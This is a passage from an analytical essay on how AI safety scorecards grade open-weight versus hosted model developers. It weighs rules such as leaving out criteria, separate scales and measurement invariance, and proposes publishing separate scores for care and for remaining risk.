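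By July 2025, AI Lab Watch had a category on misuse prevention, worth 12% of the total. Companies could earn credit for preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse "for deployments via API" once their models could enable catastrophic harm, but the wording left unclear how to score a company with no API. Meta and DeepSeek, which published the weights of their flagships, both scored 0% in the category, but so did xAI and Microsoft, and the highest score was Anthropic's 12%. The idea was not developed further because Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the scorecard in September 2025.

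### Separate scales

Ranking Digital Rights eventually went beyond leaving out questions and scored platforms and telecoms companies separately. Its 2022 scorecard of 14 platforms was the first to do this (Ranking Digital Rights, 2022), and a scorecard of 12 telecoms companies followed later that year. With separate scales, nobody has to decide how to score a missing ban. Each scale can also include criteria that would be pointless on the other, such as how long a safeguard withstands retraining. The Partnership on AI similarly organized its guidance by form of release.

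CMS combines both approaches. After spreading the missing shares, it sorts hospitals into three peer groups, according to whether they have enough data on three, four or five groups of measures, and assigns stars within each. The Quality Reporting Center explains that this is meant to compare similar hospitals. But an expert panel that the National Quality Forum convened in 2020 did not generally agree with the proposal. One difficulty is that a hospital's stars then depend on how it compares with its peers, so it could gain or lose a star by moving to another peer group, even if its care stayed the same.

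Peer groups also work better for hospitals than they would for AI companies. The American Hospital Association reports that 74% of hospitals have all five groups of measures, and thousands of hospitals get a rating. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had six companies with hosted flagships and three with open-weight ones. Readers would learn little about how careful a company is from seeing it ranked first of three. Companies such as OpenAI and Google, which host some models and release others for download, would belong in both groups.

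Separate tables don't stop people from comparing the groups. Ranking Digital Rights' *The 2022 Telco Giants Scorecard* (2022) itself reports that telecoms companies are less transparent overall than the big technology companies. If hosted and downloadable models are scored on separate scales, a government choosing between them has to make the comparison without the scorecard's help.

### When equal scores mean the same thing

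All five rules are based on a requirement that psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that people with the same amount of whatever a test measures should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A maths test full of long English word problems fails this requirement, because someone new to English will get a lower mark than a native speaker who is equally good at maths. A mark of 60 therefore indicates more maths ability in someone new to English than in a native speaker.

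For a safety scorecard that measures care, the requirement can be written as

P(score | care, form of release) = P(score | care).

Once we know how careful a company is, learning whether it hosts or publishes should not change our estimate of its score.

Suppose a host and a publisher are equally careful, and each has an 80% chance of meeting any criterion open to it. On the invented rubric, all ten criteria are open to the host, but only the six neutral ones are open to the publisher. On average, the host would meet eight criteria and score 80%, while the publisher would meet 4.8 and score 48%. If the scorer leaves out the four criteria that only the host can meet, both average 80%. Leaving them out therefore restores the score's invariance as a measure of care, at least if companies don't choose their form of release to improve their scores and the choice to publish is not itself careless.

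If the score is instead meant to measure how many of the ten controls are in place, 48% is correct and 80% would mislead, because the publisher has fewer of them. A scorecard can be fair or unfair only in relation to what it claims to measure. The OECD handbook says that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured," and many safety scorecards don't specify whether they measure how careful the company is or how well the public is protected.

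With enough companies, researchers could test for invariance statistically by matching hosts and publishers that take similar care overall, then looking for criteria that one group still meets less often. But the Future of Life Institute graded only nine companies, and the 2025 transparency index scored 13, five of which had open-weight flagships. With so few companies, even a large gap is weak evidence of bias. Suppose six of the eight closed developers (75%) and two of the five open ones (40%) met a criterion. If the form of release made no difference and eight of the 13 companies met the criterion, publishers would do at least this badly by chance about a quarter of the time (321 of the 1,287 ways to choose the eight).

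That calculation doesn't even match companies by how careful they are, and matching them would leave only a pair or two to compare. It also covers only one criterion, and with 100 criteria, some would show large gaps by chance. The OECD handbook advises against statistical analysis of how indicators relate to each other when there are few cases relative to indicators, and here there are fewer companies than indicators. Pooling several years would help only a little, since many of the same companies return and the questions change.

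The Future of Life Institute's indicator on fine-tuning divides the nine companies perfectly by how they release their models. A statistical test might well flag this split, but someone would still have to decide whether it reflects a bias or a real difference in protection. For now, scorers have to reason through each criterion, for example with the thought experiment about two equally careful developers.

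### What a scorecard could publish

No single rule suits every reader, so scorecards should publish enough for readers to see how the choice of rule affects the scores. Four additions would help a lot, and scorers could make most of them with information they already collect.

A safety scorecard could score a company's hosted and downloadable models separately, with one row for GPT-6 Astra and another for gpt-oss, for example. Scores on criteria about the whole company, such as whistleblower protection, could be copied into both rows. Ranking Digital Rights similarly examines up to five services per company, and its 2020 evaluation of Facebook covered Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger as well as Facebook itself. Scoring one hosted and one downloadable model per company would keep the work manageable. Z.AI would then have had to say which of its releases it could roll back.

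In the invented rubric, 40% of the score depends on hosting. This share is the most a publisher can lose when scorers give zero for missing host controls, so readers can compare it with the gap between two companies to see how much of that gap hosting could explain. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 27% and Meta 5%, a gap of 22 points. The category on misuse through APIs was worth 12 points, so it could not explain the whole gap even if Meta had deserved full marks. If Meta had matched Anthropic's 12% in that category, it would have gained 1.4 points. Leaving out the category would have kept Meta at about 5% and raised Anthropic to about 30%, because Anthropic scored lower in that category than it did overall.

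The Future of Life Institute's index doesn't give each indicator a fixed share of the grade. The institute could instead list the indicators that depend on a model being hosted and ask each expert roughly how much those indicators influenced the grade.

**The results under several rules.** The table shows the invented companies' scores, assuming that C has neither substitutes nor plans.

| Rule | A | B | C | C after publishing |
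|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for missing controls | 70% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Leave out what does not apply | 70% | 83% | 30% | 50% |
| Half credit for two substitutes | 70% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Full credit for plans, if the model is below the danger level | 70% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Separate scales | 70% (hosts) | 83% (publishers) | 30% (hosts) | 50% (publishers) |

A and B both rank above C under every rule that puts them on one scale, so a scorecard could report this with confidence. The order of A and B depends on the rule, so a ranking should show them as tied or undecided. The last column also shows which rules a company could exploit.

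The OECD handbook recommends this kind of test. It suggests recalculating an index with different indicators, weights and methods, and publishing the range of ranks each country could have. SDSN's *Behind the numbers* gives an example from the SDG Index, which ranks countries on the UN's development goals. Auditors from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that a difference of two or three places was not significant, while a difference of ten could be meaningful. Those figures don't apply to AI companies, since the Future of Life Institute's table has only nine places. But a similar warning would have helped readers who saw Z.AI ranked above Alibaba on a difference of 0.01 points.

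**Separate scores for care and for remaining risk.** The OECD handbook criticises indexes that mix inputs with outputs, for example by combining a country's research spending with the number of new products that result. Safety scorecards often do the same. A risk officer and a safety framework are inputs, while the help an attacker can get from a model is much closer to an output.

A care score would measure whether a company did what it reasonably could, given how it releases its model. Scorers could leave out impossible controls and give credit for substitutes, but they would have to score the decision to publish the weights. Otherwise C could again improve its score by uploading its weights. A company whose own tests found serious danger should lose a large share of the points if it publishes the weights anyway.

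A risk score would measure what a capable attacker could get from the release, regardless of how much effort the developer put into safety. For a hosted model, testers would attack the whole service, including its filters. For a downloadable one, they would retrain the weights first. Both results could go on the same scale because they measure the same thing. A small downloadable model with little dangerous knowledge might score better than a powerful hosted model with weak filters, even though the small model has no host controls.

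Averaging the two scores would undo the benefit of keeping them separate. Suppose each runs from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more care or less risk. A company with 90 for care and 10 for risk, meaning its model is very risky, would average 50, the same as a company with 50 for both. The OECD points out that in an ordinary average, a surplus in one area makes up for a deficit in another. Multiplying the scores and taking the square root would reduce the first company to 30, but its high score for care would still partly offset its low score for risk, so it is better to print the scores in two columns.

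The care score describes decisions a company made with the evidence it had, but the risk score can change even if the company does nothing new. It can get worse as attackers' tools improve or better as defenders repair flaws, so it needs a date and regular retesting.

Two columns would attract less publicity than a single grade. The OECD handbook quotes the argument that a single bottom line is extremely useful for getting the attention of the media and policymakers, and an F is easier to put in a headline than two columns are. The risk column would also have many gaps at first, since few publishers have reported tests on retrained models and hosts seldom publish results from tests run without their filters. Scorers should mark those gaps "not measured". Filling them with zeros would confuse an untested model with a dangerous one, and using an average would give companies little reason to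 run the tests.
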